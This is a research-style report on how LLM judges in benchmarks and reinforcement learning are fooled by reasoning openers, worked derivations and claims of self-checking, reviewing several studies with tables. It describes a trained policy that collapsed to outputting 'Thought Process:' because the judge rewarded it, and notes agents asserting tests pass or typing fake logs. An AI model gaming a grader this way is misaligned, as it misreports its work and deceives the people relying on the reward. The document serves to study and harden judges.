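# How displayed derivations and claims of self-verification sway LLM judges

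## Model judges, and what it means for one to be persuaded

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers use LLMs both to write answers and to grade them. To grade an answer, they give one model the question and another model's answer and ask for a verdict. A model in this role is called an LLM judge. The practice spread because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work badly on open-ended questions. An early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), reported that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another.

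Some benchmarks now rank finished models by a judge's scores. Developers also use judges in training. The judge's verdict serves as the reward, and developers adjust the model being trained, called the policy, to make highly rewarded responses more likely. Training requires many verdicts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that one model produced over 100 million sampled responses during four weeks of reinforcement learning. Programs can grade some kinds of response, for instance by running code against tests, and a judge usually grades the rest.

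Judges make mistakes, as human markers do. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but mistakes that follow a pattern don't, because a policy can learn the pattern. This report is about one such pattern, in which judges give credit for work that looks careful. A judge may accept a response whose answer is wrong or missing because the response includes an announcement that reasoning will follow, a column of algebra, or a claim that the result has been checked.

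### What a judge receives and returns

Every judge receives an instruction on how to judge (I), a question (Q) and at least one response (R). Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice*, write this input as P = (I, Q, R). The output depends on the format.

In the simplest format, the judge returns a single score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used one such judge as a baseline. It rated each response from 1 to 10, and they rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1. This takes only one call per response, but it is hard to tie each score to a fixed level of quality. Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, add that the same score may represent different quality on different questions, and that many responses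 to one question may get nearly the same score.

A pairwise judge receives two responses, so that P = (I, Q, R₁, R₂), and returns the better one or declares a tie. It needs no rating scale, but comparing every pair among n responses takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 120 for 16 responses. The order of the two responses can also sway the verdict, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted a win only when the same response won both times.

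A rubric breaks the verdict into parts. It is a list of weighted criteria, and the judge marks each as met (1) or not met (0). Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward as

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where cⱼ is the mark on criterion j and wⱼ its weight. They had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about common errors got 0.9, with a wording such that a response meets the criterion by avoiding the error. Take an invented rubric for a medical question with three criteria: the response gives the correct dose (1.0), shows how the dose follows from body weight (0.7), and states the units (0.3). A response with the wrong dose that meets the other two earns (0.7 + 0.3)/2.0 = 0.5. In a variant of the method, Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge the whole rubric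 and asked for one overall rating, which leaves the weighing to the judge. Other designs put negative weights on undesirable properties, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

Any of these formats can be used with or without the correct answer. A reference-free judge sees only the question and the response, so it has to solve the problem, check the response's steps, or guess from appearances. A reference-based judge also receives the correct answer and only has to compare the response with it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of judge as a function J(q, a\*, o) that takes the question q, the reference answer a\* and the policy's output o and returns YES or NO. A rubric can fall between the two, because its criteria may contain part of the answer. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, had the criteria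 written from reference answers that the judge did not see.

### From verdict to reward

A YES from a YES-or-NO judge becomes a reward of 1, and a NO becomes a reward of 0. Ratings and rubric scores are already numbers. Pairwise verdicts need another step, commonly computing each response's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. Yang and colleagues used win rate as a baseline for their own method, which runs repeated knockout tournaments among responses to the same question, adds up the points each response wins, and rescales the totals to between 0 and 1.

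What happens next depends on the training algorithm. Many of the studies in this field use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the policy answers the same question several times and the algorithm compares those answers with each other. Gunjal and colleagues, for instance, sampled 16 responses per question from the policy Qwen2.5-7B and had GPT-4o-mini judge them. For each response i with reward rᵢ, the algorithm computes an advantage,

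Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

The formula makes a judge's false acceptances harmful on hard questions. Suppose all eight of a policy's responses to a question are wrong. An accurate judge gives each a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. Now suppose the judge accepts two of the eight because they open with a confident phrase. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two accepted responses get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Training on that question then only teaches the policy to use the phrase more.

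### Counting a judge's mistakes

Four rates describe a judge that accepts or rejects responses. Accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right. The true-positive rate is the share of correct responses it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after someone adds a cue to the responses. The invented verdicts below cover ten responses, first without a cue and then with one.

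| Response | In truth | Verdict without the cue | Verdict with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | accept | accept |
| 2 | correct | accept | accept |
| 3 | correct | accept | accept |
| 4 | correct | accept | accept |
| 5 | correct | reject | accept |
| 6 | correct | reject | accept |
| 7 | wrong | accept | accept |
| 8 | wrong | reject | accept |
| 9 | wrong | reject | accept |
| 10 | wrong | reject | reject |

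Without the cue, the judge accepts four of the six correct responses (a true-positive rate of 67%) and one of the four wrong ones (a false-positive rate of 25%). Seven of the ten verdicts are right, so accuracy is 70%. With the cue, the judge accepts all six correct responses (100%) and three of the four wrong ones (75%). Accuracy is still 70% because the judge gains two right verdicts, on responses 5 and 6, and loses two, on responses 8 and 9. The robustness rate is 60% because six of the ten verdicts stay the same. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the cue changed four verdicts and tripled the false-positive rate.

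Chance can also lower the robustness rate. Judges often generate their verdicts with some randomness, so a verdict may change when exactly the same prompt is sent again. Ye and colleagues therefore also report a consistency rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is repeated. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased*, subtract the robustness rate from the consistency rate and call the result the excess. If repeating the prompts changed one of the ten verdicts above, the consistency rate would be 90% and the excess would be 90 − 60 = 30 points, which is the part of the change that chance does not explain.

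In a pairwise test, the judge chooses between two responses rather than accepting or rejecting one, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the better response. Measured accuracy therefore depends heavily on which response contains the cue. Lukassen and colleagues point out that a judge biased towards a cue will look harmless, or even more accurate, when the cue is in the better response, and that the harm shows only when the cue is in the worse one. The reverse is true of a judge biased against the cue.

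All of these rates except the robustness and consistency rates require knowing the correct verdict. This is easy for mathematics problems with an answer key. The correct verdict is less certain for rubrics in medicine and science, so *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* scores its candidate judges against the majority vote of a reference panel. A false positive there is a disagreement with the panel, which may be mistaken.

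### Persuasion, and three kinds of cue

A cue persuades a judge when adding it changes the verdict but not the correctness of the response. The judge was persuaded on responses 5, 6, 8 and 9 in the table. Responses 5 and 6 count even though the judge ended up right, because the answer itself had not changed and the same susceptibility produced the errors on 8 and 9.

Most experiments follow this definition, even where they do not use the word. Ye and colleagues require that a change to a response preserve its correctness and, as far as possible, its meaning, without being so trivial that the judge has nothing to react to. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, have a model rewrite the wrong response in a pair while preserving its outcome as far as possible, then check whether the judge errs more often than before. A useful control is to make a change that should alter the verdict.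 *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes both sorts of test. It inverts the content, which should flip a sound judge's verdict, and changes the layout or wording, which should not. Lukassen and colleagues similarly break the reasoning of the better response in a pair, so a high robustness rate in that test means the judge often kept its verdict when it should have changed it.

The cues discussed here differ in what a judge could check. A reasoning opener, such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step," introduces reasoning but contains none. It asserts nothing about the problem, so a judge has nothing to verify. Zhao and colleagues tested such phrases as complete responses, with no answer after them, so every acceptance is a false positive.

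A displayed derivation consists of worked steps or formal notation presented in support of an answer, whether sound or not. A judge can test it by redoing the arithmetic, checking whether each line follows from the one before, and comparing the last line with the stated answer. It can also skip these checks and respond only to the presence of the derivation.

A claim of self-verification is a statement in the response that the author has checked it, that it is correct, or that it meets the requirements. Usually the response doesn't show any checking. Zhao and colleagues left such cues, which tend to come at the end of a response, to future work. "Substituting x = 3 gives 9 = 9" is a displayed derivation because it shows the check, whereas "I substituted the solution back and it works" is a claim. A single response can contain both, and an experiment that adds them together cannot separate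 their effects.

### When a derivation is real evidence

A judge can give some weight to a derivation without being gullible. People who know how to solve a problem can usually show how, and the same may be true of a policy. How much weight a derivation deserves depends on how much more often derivations accompany correct answers than wrong ones.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of a policy's responses are correct, and that a tidy derivation appears in 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Before looking at a response, a judge should give it a 60% chance of being correct. A derivation is 1.5 times as likely to appear with a correct answer as with a wrong one, so seeing one should raise that estimate. Of 100 responses, 54 correct ones and 24 wrong ones show a derivation, so the new estimate should be 54/78, or about 69%. Only 6 of the 22 responses without a derivation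 are correct, or 27%, so a missing derivation should lower the judge's estimate by more than a derivation raises it.

So a judge that cannot solve the problem is reasonable to give the derivation a little weight, as long as these figures hold. But training changes them. If derivations earn reward, the policy learns to show one every time, so they appear in 100% of both correct and wrong responses. The likelihood ratio is then 1, the odds stay at 1.5, and the probability that a response is correct stays at 60%.

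A judge that keeps its old estimates will now do worse. Suppose it accepts any response it rates at least 65% likely to be correct. Under the old figures, it accepts the responses with derivations and rejects the bare ones, which gives a false-positive rate of 60% and an accuracy of 70%. Once the policy includes a derivation in every response, without having become any better at the problems, the judge accepts everything. Its false-positive rate rises to 100% and its accuracy falls to 60%.

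Checking a derivation's content gives a judge evidence that its presence alone does not. Suppose that a judge checks the steps and finds no fault in 85% of the derivations behind correct answers and in 10% of those behind wrong ones. Finding no fault then multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 8.5, from 1.5 to 12.75, which raises the probability to about 93%. The check still provides this evidence when every response has a derivation. The evidence weakens only if the policy learns to write wrong derivations in which the judge finds no fault, which is harder than learning a layout.

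When researchers attach a cue to responses by hand, regardless of whether they are correct, the cue carries no information about correctness, so the change in verdicts measures how much weight the judge gives it. That weight could still be reasonable if the cue is more common in correct responses among those the judge normally sees. This is a fair defence of a reference-free judge on a benchmark, but a much weaker one in training, where the policy can freely change how often the cue appears in correct and incorrect responses. It hardly applies to a reference-based judge, which has the correct answer and should not be swayed by a derivation that ends in a different number.

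### Where the definition strains

Many judges are instructed to grade more than correctness. The prompt that Lukassen and colleagues adopted from Ye and colleagues lists six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy. A reader who wants to learn a method gets more from a worked solution than from a bare number, so a judge grading helpfulness is right to prefer the worked solution. "Correctness" in the definition therefore has to mean whatever quality the judge is instructed to grade. Openers and unsupported claims are still easy to classify, since neither helps anyone. For derivations, the fair comparison is between a sound derivation and an unsound one of the same length and polish. If a judge grading helpfulness gives both the same score, it is rewarding the appearance of an explanation rather than its soundness.

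Partial credit for method makes the same difficulty more acute, because the derivation is then part of what the judge grades. *V-Rubrics* (2026) sets the reward as R = αR_ans + (1 − α)R_rub, where R_ans is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, R_rub is the rubric score, and α sets the balance. With α at 0.5, a response with a wrong answer can still earn up to half the reward, and deserves to if most of its steps are good. But the judge can now be persuaded on a single criterion, marking "justifies the formula it uses" as met because the response contains a formula and the word "therefore". *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for this by removing the evidence that a criterion requires and checking whether the judge still gives credit, which would show that it wasn't grading the evidence.

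A claim of checking sometimes comes with evidence. For example, a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands, might write that all tests pass, and the judge might also receive the log of the test run. The judge then accepts a program it would otherwise have doubted. The program is no more correct than before, so under a literal reading of the definition the judge has been persuaded. That seems wrong, because the judge has read the test results. The remedy is to keep the rest of the evidence the same, so that the judge sees the log both times and the agent's sentence only once. Any change in the verdict is then due to the sentence. The log counts as evidence only if the test software produced it, since lines the agent typed to look like a log are just another claim.

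The last case is a judge that works through every step of a wrong derivation, overlooks a sign error in the sixth, and accepts. That verdict alone does not show whether the derivation persuaded the judge. The judge might have accepted the same wrong answer with no derivation at all, in which case it lacked the skill to grade the problem and the steps made no difference. If it rejects the bare answer but accepts the answer with steps, the derivation changed the verdict. This counts as persuasion however carefully the judge read, because the definition covers only what changes a verdict, not what happens inside the judge. For the same reason, a high false-positive rate is weak evidence of persuasion without a comparison to the rate for bare answers, unless the response consists only of a cue.

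### The same weakness in people

Human readers also give credit for notation they cannot assess. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults online, all with a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research reports, and asked them to rate the quality of the research in two abstracts from 0 to 100. The abstracts came from published, well-cited papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology. For each participant, Eriksson added a final sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence presented an equation that came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in the abstract.

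The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average, a modest effect given the standard deviation of 21 points. The effect differed by field. Participants with degrees in the humanities or social science scored the abstract with the equation 6.6 points higher, and those in the "other" category, which included education, scored it 13.9 points higher. Among the 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, the difference was −1.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For medicine it was 3.0 points, but that group had only 16 people. Experience reading papers did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

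Eriksson's explanation is that people without mathematical training cannot evaluate the equation and hold it in awe, though he notes that the experiment did not test this and that the groups may differ in other ways. He cites a related 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but no more satisfying, or even less so, to neuroscientists. If he is right, the remedy is competence in the subject. This may not be true of LLM judges, because Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded an elementary mathematics problem that it solved correctly when asked separately.

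## Reasoning openers, worked steps and formal notation

A reasoning opener contains no argument, so testing one shows how much credit LLM judges give a response just for looking like reasoning. Much of the evidence comes from experiments by Zhao and colleagues, which began with a training run that went wrong.

### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions drawn from the web. As the judge, they used the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and gave it the reference answer to each question. During training, the smaller model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model, rose sharply.

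After the run, the policy was given 5,000 new questions. In 94.3% of cases its whole response was "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were sentences such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

The reward explains why the policy settled on the opener. At a 90% acceptance rate, the opener earns an average of 0.9 per response. Suppose the policy gets 40% of the questions right when it answers them (an invented figure) and the judge grades full answers accurately. Answering then earns an average of 0.4, so training moves the policy away from it. Answering would earn more than the opener only if the policy could solve more than 90% of the questions.

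### Ten empty responses

To find out whether other judges had the same weakness, Zhao and colleagues paired questions with ten fixed responses. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution". The questions came from five test sets: GSM8K (1,319 school arithmetic problems), MATH (5,000 harder problems), AIME (933 problems from an American mathematics competition), 6,000 questions from many school and university subjects, and 5,000 open-ended questions from NaturalReasoning.

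Every judge was given the reference answer. The prompt for the general-purpose models explicitly instructed them to compare only the final answers and to return NO if the response was unclear or incomplete, so a YES from them violated the prompt.

The table gives false-positive rates in percent, averaged over the five test sets with equal weight. The three columns for single responses are calculated from the rates Zhao and colleagues report for each set. Omni-Judge and General-Verifier, which other researchers trained specifically to check answers, used their own prompts.

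| Judge | Blank space | "Thought process:" | "Let's solve this problem step by step." | All ten responses | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 87.1 | 83.1 | 69.4 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 84.9 | 84.6 | 76.5 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56.8 | 79.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 20.7 | 19.0 | 34.8 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 35.1 | 25.6 | 21.3 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
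| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 17.7 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26.5 | 12.7 | 22.8 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 45.2 | 44.8 | 1.9 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 5.3 | 12.1 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

The blank space is a useful baseline because it doesn't announce any reasoning. Compared with it, "Let's solve this problem step by step." raises the acceptance rate by about 21 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for o1, so the announcement itself seems to make these judges more likely to accept a response. The two LLaMA3 models and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the blank space more often than that sentence. Their failure is just as harmful in training, but it looks more like a tendency to answer YES when there is nothing to compare than like persuasion by a show of reasoning.

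Zhao and colleagues write that punctuation alone, such as a colon, produced false-positive rates of up to 35% in GPT-4o. However, their table lists that figure (35.9%, on GSM8K) for a blank space, while a lone colon reached 24.4%.

Openers with the same meaning can get very different acceptance rates. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Solution" 40.1% of the time, but its Chinese equivalent 25.0%, the Spanish 1.9% and the Japanese 0.5%. In English, it accepted "Solution:" for 36.6% of the questions and "The solution" for only 7.6%. A word set out like a heading may suggest that a worked answer follows, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

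The rates also depend on the questions, and in opposite directions for different judges. Averaged over the ten responses, Claude 4 Sonnet's false-positive rate was 4.7% on the school arithmetic of GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME, while GPT-4o's was 21.5% on GSM8K and 3.6% on AIME. Testing either judge on only one of these sets would therefore be very misleading about its behavior on the other. All of these rates are for judges from 2025 or earlier.

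### Why larger judges did worse

Zhao and colleagues tested judges from the Qwen2.5 family, whose models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that larger models were not consistently harder to fool. The false-positive rate was lowest for the 0.5-billion model, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

The smallest model is still a poor judge. Its agreement with human graders on ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.10, while the 14-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the smallest model just compares strings and returns NO when they differ. On this account, the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters detect loose similarity of meaning but can't check details, so they return YES too often. Those with 7 and 14 billion can compare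 precisely and remain cautious. The largest ones tend to solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response. Zhao and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, prompted by seeing Claude 4 Sonnet occasionally do so.

To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer and had no problem to solve. The average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, and from 54.0% to 0.0% on AIME. But on NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

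The results on mathematics fit the self-solving hypothesis well. The NaturalReasoning result doesn't, because the judge accepted half of the empty responses without seeing the questions, so it couldn't have solved them. LLaMA3-8B also accepted 82% of the empty responses to AIME problems, few of which a model of that size could solve. And if Qwen2.5-72B ignored the response, it should have accepted different responses at similar rates, but on AIME it accepted "Solution" 90.9% of the time and a blank space 17.9% of the time. Self-solving probably explains part of the effect in some judges. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out when grading mathematics, but warn that in other subjects a judge often needs it to tell whether two answers are equivalent.

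### Retraining a judge on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues also trained judges to resist empty responses. They started from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses, which other researchers had used to turn Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into a judge called Multi-sub RM. They picked 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it NO. A typical sentence was a statement that solving the problem requires finding the mode, median and average. They checked that none of the ten test responses appeared in this material, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples.

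The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case, compared with 0.8% and 5.4% for the 32-billion-parameter judge. Multi-sub RM, which had the same starting model, prompt and 160,000 examples as the smaller judge but not the extra 20,000 truncated answers, accepted 1.1% on average and 11.5% in the worst case. The truncated answers therefore helped, but most of the drop from the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's average of 12.6% came with ordinary training on graded responses. Part of that drop may be due to the prompt, which differed between the trained and untrained judges.

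This training worked surprisingly well, given that the labels on the 160,000 examples came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a judge that accepts two thirds of empty responses. Presumably few of the responses it labelled were empty, so the student model learned mostly from its verdicts on real answers.

Retraining did little harm to performance elsewhere. The 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM. On VerifyBench, a public test of reference-based judges, it scored 94.5% against Multi-sub RM's 95.0%. On the harder version, it scored higher, at 84.4% against 82.5%.

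The same tests show that ordinary validation, such as checking a judge's agreement with people, can easily miss the problem. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the collapsed run, scored 94.3% on VerifyBench and had a kappa of 0.88 with human graders, about as good as the retrained judges on both measures.

However, the extra training examples all lacked an answer, so they teach a judge to reject a response that stops before the solution starts. The ten test responses can't show whether the training examples also help against a complete derivation that ends in the wrong number.

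### Wrong answers from stronger models

Most responses that a judge sees contain worked steps, and finding the faulty one can be hard. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied how judges handle such responses in *From Calculation to Adjudication*. Eight open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters answered questions from GSM8K, MATH and AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice quantitative problems), writing out their reasoning. The same models then judged pairs of responses to the same question without a reference answer, deciding whether both were correct, neither was, or only one was, and which. Stephan and colleagues tested all 36 pairings of the models, including each model with itself, and presented every pair of responses in both orders.

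The four best judges recognised more than 95% of the cases in which both responses were correct. They did worst when both were wrong, which fits a general tendency to accept worked answers. Results varied widely when exactly one response was correct. On MATH, Qwen2.5-14B identified it 79.6% of the time and Gemma 2 27B only 41.8%.

Stephan and colleagues then split the cases with only one correct response by which model had written it. When it came from the stronger model (the one with the higher score on that test set), judges usually chose it, in some pairings almost every time. When it came from the weaker model, their accuracy often fell below 20%. The gap between the two models' scores explained more than 78% of the variation in the judges' accuracy. The judges weren't told which model had written each response, so something in the responses led them to choose the stronger model's answer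 even when it was wrong.

Preferring the stronger model is sensible on average. Suppose one model solves 90% of the questions, another solves 60%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, only the stronger model is right on 36 and only the weaker on 6. A judge that always picks the stronger model's response, without checking any steps, is right in 36 of these 42 cases (86%) and wrong in the other six. Real judges behaved somewhat like this. The larger ones always ranked the two models in the right order overall, but using their choices to pick an answer to each question was only slightly more accurate than always using the better model. The average gain was 0.3 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

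Favouring a response because it seems to come from a stronger author is less useful in training, where all the responses to a question come from the same policy.

Stephan and colleagues think that stronger models write more convincingly and that this misleads the judges. Their data can't show that the steps are responsible, because every response had steps. The judges may instead have been misled by the questions. When a strong model gets a question wrong and a weak one gets it right, the question may well contain a trap that catches strong models, and a judge of similar strength may fall into it too. That judge would then have preferred the wrong answer even if it had seen only the two final numbers.

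Stephan and colleagues also trained simple statistical classifiers to predict each judge's verdict from surface features of the two responses. Some classifiers used the words that appeared, giving more weight to rare ones, and others used short sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb. Neither kind could follow an argument, yet they predicted 69% to 76% of the verdicts of four large judges. Stephan and colleagues conclude that LLMs "to a large degree, judge independently of the reasoning."

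The result does not fully support that conclusion. The classifier should be compared with always predicting the most common verdict, rather than with the 25% expected from guessing among four, because the verdicts were not equally common. If a judge gave the verdict "both correct" 60% of the time, a classifier could score 60% by always predicting it. Surface features can also carry real information about correctness. The words in a response reveal the topic, the topic is a clue to how hard the question is, and easy questions tend to have two correct answers. Even the verdicts of a judge that checked every step would therefore be partly predictable from such features. The result is equally consistent with judges reacting to style and with judges being right more often on easy questions.

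### The same wrong answer with and without steps

To isolate the effect of the steps, one has to show a judge the same wrong answer with and without them. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, did this in order to measure something slightly different, namely whether a justification helps a reader tell correct answers from wrong ones. The reader first sees only the question and the final answer and accepts or rejects it. Then a reader sees the same answer with its justification and gives a second verdict. This sorts the answers into four groups, and for each group Zhu and colleagues compute how often the second verdict is right:

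- v_FP, for wrong answers that the reader accepted at first: the share rejected once the justification is there.
- v_TN, for wrong answers that the reader rejected at first: the share still rejected.
- v_FN, for correct answers that the reader rejected at first: the share now accepted.
- v_TP, for correct answers that the reader accepted at first: the share still accepted.

The overall measure is the plain average, v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4. Equal weights stop a reader from scoring well by trusting a model that is usually right. A reader who accepts everything that comes with a justification scores 0, 0, 1 and 1, so v_bal is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

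The readers in the main experiments were three small LLM judges: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. To check that they could stand in for people, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 university students who had passed a screening test and had them judge responses to 40 problems from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The worked solutions did not help these students, who were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% of the time with the worked solution. Each figure rests on about 150 verdicts, so the gap could easily be chance.

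The values of v_FP and v_TN show how a justification affects verdicts on wrong answers. The table lists the acceptance rates calculated from them, in percent, for responses from several models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge.

| Responses | Accuracy of the responses | Wrong answers rejected bare, accepted with justification | Wrong answers accepted bare, accepted with justification |
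|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, MMLU | 56.3 | 15.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, MMLU | 77.1 | 64.7 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, MMLU | 83.3 | 72.5 | 94.8 |
| Grok 4, MMLU | 71.6 | 80.2 | 92.7 |
| OLMo2-7B, MATH500 | 32.9 | 9.3 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4, MATH500 | 78.7 | 26.7 | 48.5 |

Let a be the share of Grok 4's wrong MMLU answers that the judges accepted without a justification. With one, they accepted 0.927a + 0.802(1 − a), which is between 80% and 93% for any a. The justifications therefore raised the false-positive rate unless a was already above about 92%. These limits are approximate because the figures are averages over three judges.

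The same calculation for OLMo2-7B, a much weaker model, gives a limit of about 25%. If the judges accepted more than a quarter of its wrong MMLU answers when they were shown without justifications, then adding the justifications lowered the false-positive rate. A displayed derivation can therefore expose an error as well as hide it. The weak model's explanations often revealed its mistakes, while the strong models' seldom did. For Grok 4 on MATH500, the limit is about 34%, well below its limit on MMLU. This makes sense if judges can check a calculation line by line but must take a stated fact on trust.

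These conditions differ in more than the steps. When the judges saw only an answer, they could write up to 256 tokens of reasoning first, but when they saw the justification they had to reply at once. Zhu and colleagues chose this arrangement because it agreed best with the students' verdicts, but a change of verdict could come from losing the chance to reason. On the 40 MATH500 problems, they also let the judges reason in both conditions, and the justifications raised accuracy from 85.0% to 90.8%. With neither a justification to read nor reasoning of their own, the judges were right only 55.0% of the time, largely because half the problems were chosen from those that a judge had got wrong under those conditions.

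The wrong answers also differ, because strong models mostly fail on hard questions, which small judges can't easily check, and some of their "wrong" answers may be errors in the answer key. Judges accepted almost all of the best models' wrong answers in mathematics, but this is weak evidence because there were so few. Zhu and colleagues drew 200 questions from each benchmark, and DeepSeek-V3 got 98.5% of the MATH500 questions right, which leaves about three wrong answers. MMLU is better evidence because each model made dozens of errors on it.

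### What rewriting the steps changes

Comparing models confounds the quality of the writing with the difficulty of the questions. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by using the open model Tulu3.1-8B to rewrite each justification in three ways without changing the final answer. One version broke the reasoning into numbered steps, each with a single calculation, fact or inference, and added steps that the original had skipped. Another used a formal register, with consistent terms and connectives such as "therefore". The third cut repetition and filler.

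The table shows v_FP, the percentage of initially accepted wrong answers that the judges rejected after seeing each version. A higher number means the judges caught more errors. The last column reports results for a different method, described below.

| Responses | Original | Numbered steps | Formal register | Shortened | With other attempts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | 56.2 | 38.3 | 37.6 | 37.2 | 63.3 |
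| Tulu3.1-8B, GSM8K | 42.4 | 36.3 | 34.9 | 32.5 | 60.6 |
| OLMo2-7B, GSM8K | 52.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 34.7 | 68.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH500 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 70.9 | 68.3 | 76.6 |
| Tulu3.1-8B, MATH500 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 60.9 | 64.1 | 70.8 |
| OLMo2-7B, MATH500 | 67.7 | 71.6 | 64.2 | 66.2 | 73.3 |

On GSM8K, all three rewrites made errors harder to catch. Tidying by a second model, which all three went through, is a more likely cause than the numbering or the formal tone, because the shortened version made errors at least as hard to catch. The second model may have removed a clumsy phrase or an odd jump that gave the error away. These rates also come from small groups, since Llama3.1-8B got only about 44 of the 200 GSM8K questions wrong, and the judges had at first accepted only some of those answers.

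On MATH500, numbered steps raised the catch rate by three or four points for all three models. But for Llama3.1-8B and Tulu3.1-8B, the judges also rejected more correct answers, so numbering mostly made them stricter. Averaged over right and wrong answers, v_bal changed by +0.012 for Llama3.1-8B, −0.010 for Tulu3.1-8B and +0.030 for OLMo2-7B.

Knowledge questions give the clearest case of persuasion by format. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, presenting Tulu3.1-8B's justifications as numbered steps made the judges more likely to accept answers they had at first rejected, whether correct or wrong. Acceptance rose from 51% with the original justification to 68% for correct answers, and from 11% to 21% for wrong ones. Tulu3.1-8B's and OLMo2-7B's responses on MMLU showed the same pattern, but Llama3.1-8B's did not. Since the final answers were unchanged, the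 extra acceptances of wrong answers are persuasion in the sense used here. The numbered version also spelled out steps that the original had left implicit, so the added content may have contributed as well as the layout.

In mathematics, the consistent gains came from new information. In Zhu and colleagues' reflect-and-rephrase method, the rewriting model compares the response with other attempts at the same question, then rewrites the justification to mark where they disagree. This method brought an improvement in all six rows of the table (last column).

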